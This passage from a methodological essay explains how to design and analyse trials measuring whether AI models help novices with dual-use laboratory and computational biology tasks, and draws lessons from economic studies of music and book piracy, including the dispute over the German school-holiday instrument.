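Skill with AI also matters. One expert at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed at the same task after six months of practice. Active Site gave all participants four hours of training in using AI before assigning them to arms. Even so, some people in the AI arm hardly used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing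 cells, the only task on which Hong and colleagues could test this. This does not show that skill with AI is unimportant, since participants chose how much to use the models and those who were struggling may have asked more questions. To measure the effect of skill, researchers would have to randomise the training too.

### Which task to set

The task has to resemble a step towards harm without being one. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, list five requirements in order of importance. A good task is safe even when a novice makes mistakes. Very few people can complete it without AI. It represents something the wrongdoer would need to do. It divides into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one. Its results depend as little as possible on an observer's judgement.

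They drew up this list after a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees without laboratory experience tried a common procedure with harmless bacteria. Five had the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people in the AI group and one in the internet-only group completed all the steps. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A chemical test confirmed that three people in the AI group and two in the internet-only group had made the intended product.

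Romero-Severson and colleagues describe these numbers as consistent with uplift, but even if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the first one, in AI's favour, about a quarter of the time. The task also turned out to be too easy for the control group, partly because an expert stepped in when people got stuck. That was reasonable in a pilot meant to find out where people fail, but in a trial meant to measure uplift, it would give the control group the expert help that the model might replace.

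Written tasks produce quite different results from practical ones. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI, by a fixed rule rather than at random. The researchers randomly assigned the other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, to one condition.

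AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure rather than success rates. The novices with AI outscored experts working without it on three of the four problem sets that both groups attempted. The models working alone often scored higher than the novices with AI.

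Participants in Zhang's study and the Active Site trial used several of the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Uplift was large in Zhang's written test but hard to detect in Active Site's laboratory work. The most likely explanation is that a written problem calls for knowledge that a model can supply directly, while laboratory work also takes manual skill and judgement. Participants in both arms of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A written test may therefore be a good guide to uplift in planning but a much weaker guide to uplift in carrying out a plan.

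Even the instructions can change the result. In one of Zhang's eight problem sets, every participant received the key scientific paper along with the task. This was the only set in which the control group outscored the AI group, by 0.58 to 0.53. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI would have helped most with finding the paper, and that handing it out removed this advantage.

A trial that finds no uplift on one route to harm does not rule out uplift on others. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues stressed this point and said that researchers have to narrow a misuse scenario to study it at all.

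### Keep AI out of the control arm

Participants in the control arm of an uplift trial can open a chatbot in seconds, whereas control patients in a drug trial usually cannot get the drug. When control participants do use a chatbot, researchers call it contamination. It makes the arms more alike, so the trial usually underestimates uplift.

Active Site issued its own laptops and phones and blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, including the AI summaries in search engines. Participants could read forums but not post, and could not use email or messaging apps. The two arms worked in separate spaces, and everyone agreed not to study the tasks at home. In exit surveys, four of the 76 people in the internet arm admitted occasionally using AI to study. Excluding these four did not change any of the conclusions.

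A little cheating does limited damage. If a fraction c of the control arm secretly gets the full benefit of AI, then:

> measured difference = true difference × (1 − c)

With four cheats among the 76 people in the control arm, a true difference of 14.3 percentage points would appear as 13.5. If 30% of the control arm cheated, it would appear as 10. Researchers can correct for people who ignore their assignment by using the assignment as an instrumental variable, but they need to know how many people cheated, and surveys will miss anyone who lies. Some of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommend an amnesty at the end of the trial, when participants can confess without losing their pay.

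Participants with AI might also explain a technique they have learned to participants in the control arm, who then benefit from the model without using it. Separate rooms and sessions reduce this risk, although a wrongdoer working in a group could benefit in the same way.

Paying participants a bonus for success makes them behave more like determined wrongdoers, but it also gives the control arm a reason to cheat. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out AI use outside their platform, but they thought it unlikely because most participants on the written tasks worked on site for an hourly wage that did not depend on their results. Active Site paid participants by the hour and added a bonus for completing the trial.

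Participants will know which arm they are in, because no placebo for a chatbot exists. People with AI may try harder because they expect to succeed, or check their work less carefully because they trust the model. These effects belong in the estimate to some extent, since real users also know that they are using AI. Volunteers who hoped for the AI arm might also give up early if they are assigned to the control arm. The estimate should exclude this effect, because a wrongdoer who has never thought of using AI does not feel deprived of it. In the Active Site trial, both arms reported similar effort and frustration, which suggests that the effect of disappointment was small.

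Researchers can at least hide the group assignment from the people who judge the results. At Active Site, participants worked under code names, and two couriers collected their samples and mixed those from both arms before assessment. The assessors and analysts did not know who had used AI.

### How long to run

Time limits affect measured uplift because a model can make people faster without making them more likely to succeed in the end. Active Site's participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions, far more time than the 16 hours in Anthropic's virology trial. Half of the AI arm had succeeded at cell culture (growing and maintaining living cells) by about day 31, and half of the internet arm by about day 45. Stopping the trial after a month would have shown a wider gap between the arms than giving everybody as long as they liked. The right length for a trial therefore depends on whether the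 wrongdoers face a deadline.

Longer trials lose more people. Of the 153 participants, 25 left early or missed too many sessions, 12 from the internet arm and 13 from the AI arm. Hong and colleagues kept everyone in the main analysis and counted anyone who left before completing a task as failing it. This can understate what people would have achieved by staying, but it preserves the comparison created by random assignment.

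The alternative is to analyse only those who stayed. Among them, 79.7% of the AI arm and 62.5% of the internet arm succeeded at cell culture. This difference was statistically significant, while the difference among all participants was not. But people decide to leave after they know their assignment. If frustrated participants in the internet arm quit while equally frustrated ones in the AI arm carried on, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable. Nearly equal numbers dropped out of each arm, which is reassuring but does not prove that the same kinds of people left.

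The model may also change before the trial ends. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed a model refusing more requests after an unannounced update, and the earlier version was no longer available. In a three-month study, the expert said, "you're comparing apples and oranges". Active Site added new models as companies released them, including GPT-5 about six weeks into the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. Everyone in the AI arm got them at the same time, so the comparison between the arms remains fair, but the result describes a changing set of models rather than any single model. A developer testing its own model can avoid this problem by freezing the version, but an outside researcher needs the developer to guarantee access to a fixed version, which the experts recommended.

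### Define success and register the plan

If researchers choose the measure of success after seeing the data, they can nearly always find one that shows uplift and another that shows none. Registering a plan with an independent archive before the trial prevents this. The plan should state the main outcome, the threshold for success, the number of participants, the statistical test and how dropouts will be handled. For a trial that will inform a release decision, it should also state what result would change the decision.

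Active Site registered its trial before participants began work. It registered a detailed analysis plan later, before anyone on the research team knew who was in which arm. The main outcome was completion of all three central tasks. Instruments measured nearly all the results, which left little room for judgement.

The team still had to change the plan. On the second day, it introduced an easier standard for moving on from the first task because so few people were passing. After the trial, it realised that participants had received too little material to reach the threshold for producing virus particles, so it cut the threshold to a fifth of the original. It also replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. The team did not know who had used AI, so it could not have chosen these changes to favour either arm.

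Each task also had an intermediate milestone, and Hong and colleagues later divided four of the tasks into smaller steps. The share of participants who reached a step was higher in the AI arm for 21 of the 22 steps. Measures of partial progress use information that a pass-or-fail result discards, and they can reveal uplift when hardly anyone finishes. But they measure harm less directly, because someone who gets twice as far and still fails has not produced anything, although they might finish with more time.

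### What the trial found

The table shows the results for both arms. The percentages for the other four tasks follow from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least this large in AI's favour if AI made no difference.

| Task | Internet arm | AI arm | Risk ratio | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 | 0.33 |
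| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.06 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 | 0.29 |
| **All three central tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.79** | **0.76** |

The central tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Five people in the internet arm completed all three, as did four in the AI arm. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

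The AI arm did better on four of the five tasks, but no single difference was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues therefore combined all five in one statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps. (The main outcome's interval has the same upper limit by coincidence.) They had not planned this analysis, so it carries less weight than the main outcome, but it is the best single summary of the trial. It suggests that the uplift is modest and that a threefold increase on a typical task is unlikely.

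That conclusion applies to novices using mid-2025 models, which developers have replaced several times since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

### Why the trial was too small

A trial's power is its probability of detecting a real effect. Active Site's team had expected 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the central tasks. They recruited about 75 people per arm, the number needed for 90% power to detect a gap that size. Specialists and experienced forecasters, asked separately, predicted 12% and 27%. All these predictions were too high. Much of the error came from cloning, which the team had assumed 58.5% would complete without AI and 85.5% with it. The models often gave participants incorrect technical details for that task.

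The trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, and 73% power to detect a tripling, given the internet arm's actual success rate. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each arm, about four times as many as Active Site had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Romero-Severson and colleagues want tasks that almost nobody in the control arm can complete. Such a task makes uplift easy to detect only if many people can complete it with AI. If nobody succeeds without AI and 20% succeed with it, a trial needs about 30 people per arm for 80% power. If only 5% succeed with it, the trial needs about 150 per arm. Active Site's sequence was hard for both arms, so the researchers had little to compare. A pilot with a few people in each arm would have revealed the problem if it had run for the full eight weeks.

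Romero-Severson and colleagues go further, arguing from their own experience that people and circumstances vary too much for significance tests to make sense in uplift studies, and that researchers should aim for a rich description of how AI changes what people do. Such descriptions can show where a model helps or misleads, and developers can use them to design safeguards. But a company deciding whether uplift exceeds a limit needs an estimate of its size, with an interval that accurately reflects the uncertainty, and a study of ten people is too small to provide that.

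### How many would have succeeded anyway?

The cell-culture task had enough successes to estimate the would-have-succeeded-anyway share. With success rates of 55.3% in the internet arm and 68.8% in the AI arm, and assuming that AI never caused anyone to fail, the share is:

> 55.3 ÷ 68.8 ≈ 80%

Sampling error alone leaves a wide range around that figure, from about 62% to 100%.

The assumption may well be false. The models misled participants on the cloning task, and an early version of the Los Alamos pilot used a chatbot that told people to press red buttons on equipment that had none. Some people in Active Site's AI arm may have failed at cell culture because they followed bad advice. If so, AI must have caused more of the successes, because the overall success rates have to stay the same.

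The table shows the two extremes, as percentages of the AI arm. Both are fully consistent with the trial's results.

| What would happen to the person | AI never causes a failure | AI causes as many failures as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with or without AI | 55.3% | 24.1% |
| Succeeds only with AI | 13.5% | 44.7% |
| Succeeds only without AI | 0% | 31.2% |
| Fails with or without AI | 31.2% | 0% |

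In both columns, the first two rows add up to 68.8%, the success rate with AI, and the first and third add up to 55.3%, the success rate without it. The proportion of people who succeeded only because of AI could therefore be anywhere from 13.5% to 44.7%. (Hong and colleagues give the difference between the arms as 13.6 points because they subtracted before rounding.) Of the people who succeeded with AI, between 35% and 80% could have been people who would have succeeded anyway.

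The general rule, where p₁ is the success rate with AI and p₀ the rate without it, is:

> max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share who succeed only with AI ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

The lower limit holds because enough people must have benefited from AI to account for the difference in success rates between the arms. The upper limit holds because everyone who succeeds only with AI belongs both to the group that succeeds with it and to the group that fails without it, so their number cannot exceed the size of either group.

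A better trial would not narrow this range by itself. With a million participants, no cheating and no dropouts, it would measure 68.8% and 55.3% almost exactly, but each participant would still work either with AI or without it. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus proves this limitation for the reverse problem of estimating the share of people whom a change harms. Even unlimited data from a perfect experiment can only place that share between two limits, except in special cases.

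If nobody can complete the task without AI, then p₀ is zero, both limits equal p₁, and every success is due to AI. This is another reason for trial designers to choose a task that nobody in the control arm can complete. A low success rate without AI is not enough. On Active Site's main outcome, between 0% and 5.2% of people succeeded only because of AI. That range is narrow, but anywhere from none to all of the four successes in the AI arm could have happened without AI.

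Kallus also shows that information about participants can tighten the limits. Suppose that researchers give everyone a reasoning test before the trial and find the following:

| Group (half the participants each) | Success without AI | Success with AI | Succeed only with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 80% | 90% | 10% to 20% |
| Low scorers | 30% | 48% | 18% to 48% |
| Everyone, ignoring the scores | 55% | 69% | 14% to 45% |
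| Everyone, using the scores | 55% | 69% | 14% to 34% |

The scores lower the upper limit from 45% to 34%, because few high scorers would fail without AI, so the model can have made the difference for only a few of them. Active Site gave participants a reasoning test, and those with higher scores were more likely to succeed at cell culture. But the test came at the end of the trial, and only 127 people took it. Researchers who want to narrow the limits should test everyone before assigning them to groups at random.

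How much this uncertainty matters depends on the question. Suppose the cell-culture percentages applied to a kind of fraud, and investigators found 40 frauds that criminals had completed with a model's help. The model would have been essential to somewhere between 8 and 26 of them. The net increase would be 8 in either case, because at the upper extreme the model would also have ruined 18 frauds that would otherwise have succeeded. A developer deciding whether a release adds harm can work with the net figure, but a court deciding whether the model was necessary for one particular fraud would need the share of completed frauds for which it was essential.

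### Field experiments on piracy

Economists have now published at least two controlled experiments on piracy.

Hardy, Krawczyk and Tyrowicz (2025), in *Internet "piracy" and book sales*, persuaded Polish publishers to supply fairly new and popular titles. They grouped similar books, mostly in pairs, and chose half of each group at random for protection. For a year, an agency searched the internet for unauthorised copies of the protected books and demanded their removal. For the other books, it only counted the copies. The publishers did not know which of their books were protected, so they could not adjust their advertising in response.

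The removals made pirated copies of the protected books scarcer and harder to find. Sales of those books were about 5% higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The final sample contained 239 titles, and Hardy and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 900 for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% effect.

An earlier, unpublished version of the study, *Internet piracy and book sales* (2024), concluded that removing the copies "had no bearing on legal sales". The published version drops that claim and estimates an effect of about 9%, by combining the data with a British study of website blocking, which found that legal consumption rose by 7% to 12%. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate comes mostly from the British study. When they gave that study less weight, the lower end of their range fell to 1%.

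So the same experiment has supported both "no effect" and "about 9%", although its data alone could not distinguish between them. Someone could do the same with the Active Site trial by quoting either the main outcome or the combined estimate. Borrowing from earlier research is legitimate if the reader can see how much it contributes, but uplift researchers have few earlier trials to borrow from, and those tested older models.

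The second experiment studied actual pirates. *The Effect of Subscription Video-on-Demand on Piracy* (Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and Smith, 2017) describes a trial with a telecommunications company's customers who had used BitTorrent. The sample was more than 10,000 households, according to Meadows's summary of the study. A random selection of them received ten premium channels of films and television programmes, free and on demand, for 45 days.

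These households watched 4.6% more television and downloaded 4.2% less data. On average, they were just as likely to use BitTorrent as before, but where the free films closely matched a household's tastes, the probability of using it fell by 18% and the amount of data uploaded fell by 45%. An uplift trial can also miss an effect like this if it only measures the average, since a model might greatly help only a few people, and those few might cause most of the harm. To detect this, researchers need a large sample and a list of the relevant characteristics before they start, because anyone who searches through enough subgroups will find an effect in one of them by chance.

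| | Pirated books | Free video | AI misuse trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers assign at random | Removal of pirated copies | A free legal alternative | Access to the model |
| Whose behaviour they observe | Real book buyers | Real past pirates | Volunteers standing in for wrongdoers |
| What they measure | Actual sales | Actual viewing and internet use | Success at a harmless task |
| What they cannot control | Copies that the agency misses | Whether households stop pirating | Whether volunteers behave like wrongdoers |

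The piracy researchers could observe the people and outcomes they cared about, but they could not switch piracy on or off. Their experiments therefore measure the effect of a policy, such as removing copies, and neither yields a displacement rate. For that, Hardy and colleagues would also need to know how many downloads the removals prevented. Uplift researchers can control access to the model almost completely, but they have to study substitutes for both the people who might misuse it and the harm they might cause.

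The book experiment paired similar titles before the random draw, and this method would transfer well to uplift studies. Researchers could pair participants with similar reasoning scores and randomly assign one of each pair to the AI arm. This would make the arms more alike and the estimate more precise, with little extra effort.

Hardy and colleagues also randomised a protection rather than a danger. Nobody could ethically give a random half of suspected fraudsters a more helpful model. But a developer that is about to introduce a new safeguard, and cannot switch it on for everyone at once, could randomly choose which accounts get it first. It could then study real users, including any wrongdoers. However, publishers could report how many books they had sold, whereas a developer sees only what people ask its model and seldom learns whether a fraud or an attack followed.

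## Use an instrument when use cannot be randomised

When researchers cannot randomise use, they can sometimes find an instrument, an outside factor that leads some people to use something more than others do.

An instrument must change how much people use the technology (relevance) and have no other connection with the outcome (exclusion). Researchers can check relevance in their data, but they can rarely prove exclusion, so they usually have to argue for it.

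### Divide one difference by another

The simplest estimator compares people who got the push with people who did not:

> effect of use = difference in outcomes ÷ difference in use

In a randomised trial, the assignment is the instrument. Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 people to an AI arm and 1,000 to a control arm, but 100 people in the AI arm never open the chatbot and 300 in the control arm secretly use one.

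| | AI arm | Control arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI | 900 (90%) | 300 (30%) | 60 points |
| Succeeded | 310 (31%) | 220 (22%) | 9 points |

The estimated effect of using AI is 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15 percentage points. The raw difference of 9 points understates the effect because the assignment changed AI use for only 60 people in every 100. The earlier correction for cheating in the control arm is the same calculation when everyone in the AI arm uses AI.

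Comparing users with non-users, regardless of assignment, would overstate the chatbot's effect because the people who sought out a forbidden chatbot were unusually determined. Suppose 420 of the 1,200 users succeeded (35%) and 110 of the 800 non-users did (14%). The gap is 21 points, well above the true effect. Dividing the difference in success rates between the two arms by the difference in their usage rates avoids this error because it only compares the arms, which random assignment made alike.

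The 15-point estimate describes only the people whose AI use depended on their assignment, about 600 in each arm. The assignment changed nothing for the other 400, because about 300 would use AI either way and about 100 would never use it. Statisticians call the effect on the 600 a local average treatment effect. Estimating it also requires that nobody does the opposite of their assignment, using AI only when told not to.

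The data also give the success rates of those 600 people with and without AI. In the control arm, 100 of the 700 non-users succeeded. In the AI arm, 10 of the 100 non-users did, and these are the people who would never use AI. Subtracting them from the control arm's non-users leaves 90 successes among 600 people, a 15% success rate without AI. Among users, 300 of 900 succeeded in the AI arm and 120 of 300 in the control arm. Subtracting the control arm's users leaves 180 successes among 600 people, a 30% success rate with AI. AI therefore doubled the success rate of these 600 people. The trial can't estimate AI's effect on the 300 who would have found a chatbot anyway, and the most determined wrongdoers probably resemble them.

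If the push had changed use by 5 points instead of 60, the analyst would divide by 0.05, which multiplies every error in the outcome by 20. If the push also raised success by one point through some other route, that would add 20 points to the estimate. Chance errors grow too, and halving the change in use roughly quadruples the number of participants a trial needs. Economists call an instrument weak if it barely changes use. Combining many weak instruments does not solve the problem, because it biases the estimate towards the misleading result of comparing users with non-users.

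### German holidays and American record sales

The best-known instrument in piracy research is the German school calendar. *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales* (Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf, 2007) used it to estimate how downloading affected album sales in the United States. The download data came from the logs of two servers on OpenNap, a small file-sharing network descended from Napster, and covered 8 September to 31 December 2002. The logs recorded 1.75 million transfers, about 0.01% of all downloads in the world. These direct records of what people downloaded were an advance on the surveys that earlier researchers had mostly relied on.

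They measured sales with weekly figures from more than 14,000 American shops. They drew 680 albums at random from 2,282 on the music charts, in proportion to each genre's sales. A program compared the 260,889 songs Americans had downloaded from the servers with the 10,271 songs on those albums, and found 47,709 matches. Nearly all the unmatched downloads were songs from other albums; when the researchers checked 2,000 of them by hand, they found only five that the program should have matched.

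Americans got 16.5% of their downloads from users in Germany, more than from any other foreign country. German teenagers on holiday had more time to share files and could stay up late enough to be online during the American evening. This mattered in 2002 because finding and downloading a song typically took 20 minutes. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf found that a typical increase in the number of students on holiday shortened the wait before a download started by about an eighth. Germany's 16 states stagger their holidays to spread out tourists and traffic, so the dates have no obvious connection with what music Americans want to hear.

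Popular albums attract both buyers and downloaders, so in a direct comparison each recorded download went with 1,093 extra sales. Following the same albums over time reduced this to 277. The researchers then brought in the holidays. Each extra million students on holiday added 0.671 recorded downloads per album per week, compared with an average of 4.36, and about two extra sales. Dividing 2 by 0.671 gives roughly 3 extra sales per recorded download, with a standard error of 194. The estimate is therefore statistically indistinguishable from zero. (The sales figures look large because each recorded download stands for thousands that the servers did not see.)

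Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf also found no significant effect in versions of the model with added instruments, such as whether the band was touring Germany that week. They concluded that file-sharing had reduced the industry's sales by at most 24.1 million albums in 2002. That is 3% of sales and less than a third of that year's fall of 80 million.

This limit is not very secure, because 24.1 million is the median of the limits from the paper's models. By the paper's formula, the model that uses only the number of students on holiday cannot rule out a loss of about 92 million albums, which is more than the whole fall in sales. Many of the tighter limits come from models that let the effect of the holidays differ by album, which amounts to using more than 600 instruments. If most of those are weak, they bias the estimate towards the direct comparison, in which downloading appears to help sales.

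Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf also looked at summers, when students leave their fast campus connections and the number of American file-sharers drops by 12%. This comparison could not have detected a 10% loss of sales. If downloading hurt sales, summer's share of annual sales should have risen once file-sharing began, and it rose only from 37.0% to 37.2%. But if file-sharing cut sales by 10%, the summer drop in users would raise the share only to about 37.3%, and the share had varied between 36.4% and 37.8% even before Napster.

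### Could German students matter that much?

The economist Stan Liebowitz has criticised the holiday study since it appeared. One of his main objections is that the holidays seem to affect American downloading far too much. If a million students on holiday add 0.671 downloads to an average of 4.36, then sending 6.5 million students back to school would end American file-sharing. *Stan Liebowitz Applies the Laugh Test to the O/S File-Sharing Paper* (Wright, 2010) quotes a version in which only 2 million Germans would need to turn off their computers, while about 100 million other people went on sharing files. This number is presumably lower than 6.5 million because only some students shared files.

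In *The effect of file sharing on record sales, revisited* (2016), Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf replied that a few heavily downloaded albums drive the estimate. Going from no students on holiday to all students on holiday adds 8.3 downloads, less than the average for albums with any downloads that week. Liebowitz answered in *Responding to Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's Attempted Defense of Their Piracy Paper* (2017) that even among those albums, the end of a typical holiday would cut downloads by 72%.

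A skewed distribution can explain why a regression predicts a fall of more than 100%, but not why German schoolchildren have such a large effect on American downloads. In the holiday model, an ordinary change in the number of schoolchildren on holiday changes American downloads by half. Yet if every German had logged off, Americans would have lost the source of only about a sixth of their downloads, though slower transfers might have deterred some more.

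Liebowitz also estimated how many files the holidays could have affected. He halved Germany's 16.5% share, because other sources suggested that the two servers had too many German users. He then estimated that schoolchildren supplied about 15% of German files and that a typical holiday affected a quarter of them:

> 16.5% × 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.25 ≈ 0.3%

Further adjustments, including one for weekends, reduced this to 0.14% of the files available to Americans. Liebowitz's *Why the Oberholzer-Gee/Strumpf Article on File Sharing Is Not Credible* (2016) calls this far too little to have had a measurable effect.

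Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf disputed nearly every step. A monitoring company had put the German share of users at 12.6%, close to their own figure of 13.5%. Vocational students over 17 and children under 12 also had school holidays and shared files. If file-sharing was mainly for people under 24, schoolchildren made up about 50% of users. They also argued that an instrument depends on how much the number of students on holiday varies, not on the average number.

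Liebowitz accepted the point about variation, but calculated that the share of students on holiday changed by only 13 percentage points in an average week. This halved his estimate to 0.07%. When he also accepted the 50% share, the estimate rose to only 0.23%. He added that the monitoring company had observed a line serving about 10,000 customers in Israel, which is a poor guide to where Americans got their music.

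### Errors in the holiday data

The published average of 9.855 million students on holiday out of 12.491 million, or 79%, cannot be right. Liebowitz found it to be about four times too high. By his count, every German student was at school in seven of the 17 weeks, so even if all of them had been on holiday in the other ten, the average could not have exceeded 59%, or about 67% after allowing for albums that were not yet on sale.

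Liebowitz also found that American downloads on the two servers tended to be lower in weeks when more German students were on holiday, the opposite of what the instrument requires. A mislabelled variable could explain both problems. If it counted students at school instead of on holiday, an average of 79% would be about right and the relationship would change sign. This is a guess that only the original data could confirm.

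While writing his response, Liebowitz found that the holiday and download data were misaligned by a week. The published chart shows almost no German students on holiday in the week beginning 22 December, although every state's Christmas break began on the 23rd. The study therefore compared each week's downloads with the previous week's holidays.

These errors could easily produce a false relationship. The study has 10,093 observations, one for each album in each week, but every album in a given week has the same holiday figure, so the main instrument takes at most 17 different values. Anything else that rose and fell over those weeks could look like an effect of the holidays, and a standard error that treats the albums as independent would make the estimated effect look more precise than it is.

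The download data are also in dispute. Weekly American downloads on the servers ranged from 1,347 to 29,755. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf attributed much of the increase to new albums entering their sample. But Liebowitz had used the figures from before downloads were matched to albums, and those fluctuate in nearly the same way. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf also reported a correlation of 0.49 with file-sharing traffic on a university network. Liebowitz calculated −0.68 and printed both series, one of which broadly rises while the other falls.

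Outsiders cannot settle these points because Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf have not published their download records. On the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Liebowitz (2017) said that the pair had promised to release them, then told reporters four years later that they had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Gelman cautioned that this was one side of the story. A commenter pointed out that Liebowitz ran a centre with record-industry funding and served as an expert witness for record companies. Those ties are a reason to check his arithmetic, and readers can check much of it using only the published tables.

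Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf have the stronger argument on exclusion. Liebowitz objected in *The Oberholzer-Gee/Strumpf File-Sharing Instrument Fails the Laugh Test* (2010) that German holidays were related to American record sales, since both rise at Christmas, for instance. But Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf allowed for time trends and found much the same result without the December data. Liebowitz left the objection out of his 2016 article, conceding that such controls might remove the problem.

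The 2016 reply does not address the impossible 79% average or the negative relationship between holidays and total downloads, and the one-week mismatch was discovered only after the reply. Until someone explains these problems, the study is not good evidence that piracy was harmless or that it was harmful.

### Internet skill as an instrument

Zentner (2006), in *Measuring the effect of file sharing on music purchases*, corrected for musical taste with two instruments that have the opposite weakness, the speed of people's internet connections and their sophistication as internet users. A postal survey in seven European countries had recorded both in October 2001. Zentner used them to estimate the 30% fall in the probability of buying music mentioned earlier.

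From this, Zentner calculated that sales in 2002 would have been 7.8% higher without downloads. The calculation assumes that 15% of people download and that they are twice as likely to buy as everyone else. Downloaders then make 0.30 of every 1.15 purchases, and 30% of 0.30 is 0.09, which is 7.8% of 1.15. However, if the 30% is a reduction from what downloaders would otherwise have bought, the same assumptions give about 11%.

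Fast connections and internet skill make downloading easier, so relevance is not a problem. Exclusion is much more doubtful. Music lovers might pay for broadband in order to download. People with fast connections would then have bought more music anyway, and the estimate would understate the harm. Or a fast connection might lead people to spend their evenings on games and websites instead of albums, and the estimate would wrongly include those lost sales in the harm from file-sharing. Zentner could control for income, age and ownership of electronic goods, but not for everything that leads people to get a fast connection.

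Rob and Waldfogel's study of American students used access to broadband in a similar way. It covered 412 students at four colleges, according to *Movie Piracy and Displaced Sales in Europe*. When the college is the instrument, the instrument has only four values, and any other difference between the colleges could affect the result. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf considered those estimates too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

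Technical skill would be a worse instrument for AI misuse than it was for piracy. People who are good with computers are more likely to use AI, but they are also better at writing malware without it, so an analyst using this instrument would attribute the effect of their skill to the model.

### Choose a push for AI use

These disputes suggest tests for any proposed instrument. The analyst should measure the change in use directly and ask whether its size is believable, given the alternatives available. The instrument should reach people for reasons unrelated to their chance of doing harm, and it should affect harm only by changing use. The people whose use it changes should be the people the study is about, and someone has to record the outcome. An outsider should be able to check the data, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

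The table applies the tests to three possible instruments. No published study of misuse appears to have used any of them, so the assessments are inferences.

| Test | Staggered launch | Usage limit | Offer of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it change use enough? | Only if people lack a similar model | Only for heavy users who do not open a second account | Yes, if most participants are beginners |
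| Is it unrelated to the risk of harm? | Only if the order is random | Only if the limit varies at random | Yes, if the offer is random |
| Could it affect harm in another way? | Yes, through publicity and better defences | Possibly, if the limit also affects defenders | Yes, if the training teaches the task |
| Whose use does it change? | People waiting for this model | Heavy users | People who would not have learned by themselves |
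| Can researchers see the outcome? | By region, from crime reports | Rarely | Yes, in a trial |

#### Staggered launches

One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that phased product launches are an underused opportunity for experiments. Companies often cannot give a new product to everyone at once, so running an experiment with academics would add little burden. But the launch order may not be random. If paying subscribers get a model first, they may differ from everyone else in money, skill and motives. To make the order random, the company would have to draw lots among accounts or regions that it is equally ready to serve.

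Suppose a company launches a model in a random half of a country's regions. A month later, 2,000 more people per 100,000 use it in those regions than in the others, and the police there record 505 frauds per 100,000 people, compared with 500 in the other regions. The estimate is 5 ÷ 2,000, or one extra fraud for every 400 additional users. But if publicity about AI scams in the launch regions made victims 1% more likely to report a fraud, that alone would produce the five extra reports.

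Banks and security firms in the launch regions would also get the model and might use it to stop frauds. The study would then measure the net effect of the launch, which is useful to a government but is not the uplift that the model gives to fraudsters. Fraudsters in a launch region can also defraud people in regions without the model. If crime reports give only the victim's address, the extra frauds will appear in both groups of regions and the difference between them will shrink.

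Analysts can check for some of these problems by comparing the two groups of regions. Fraud rates should have been similar before the launch, and rates of offences that a chatbot can hardly affect, such as pickpocketing, should stay similar afterwards. If pickpocketing reports also rise in the launch regions, something other than the model has probably changed.

A staggered launch has an advantage over a trial that supplies a rival's model, because people still waiting for access have to find their own alternatives. The comparison therefore includes those who never find one.

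#### Usage limits

Many AI services cap how much a person can use them. Comparing people who reach the cap with people who do not has the same flaw as comparing users with non-users, because people who reach it have chosen to use the model heavily. A cap that the company lowers after suspicious behaviour is worse, since it singles out likely wrongdoers. To create an instrument, the company would have to set slightly different caps for randomly chosen accounts.

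Even then, the cap affects only people who would have exceeded it. Someone running an automated scam might reach it, but a fraudster who needs one good template would not. The estimate would therefore reflect uplift in the scale of misuse more than whether a novice can get started. Some heavy users would open second accounts, so a developer that counts use by account would overestimate how much the cap reduced use. Dividing the change in harm by that inflated reduction would understate the harm per use.

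#### Randomly offered training

Researchers can also use an encouragement design, in which they leave everyone free to use AI and randomly offer some people help in using it. This design suits trials in which participants refuse to work without AI, as many of METR's software developers did.

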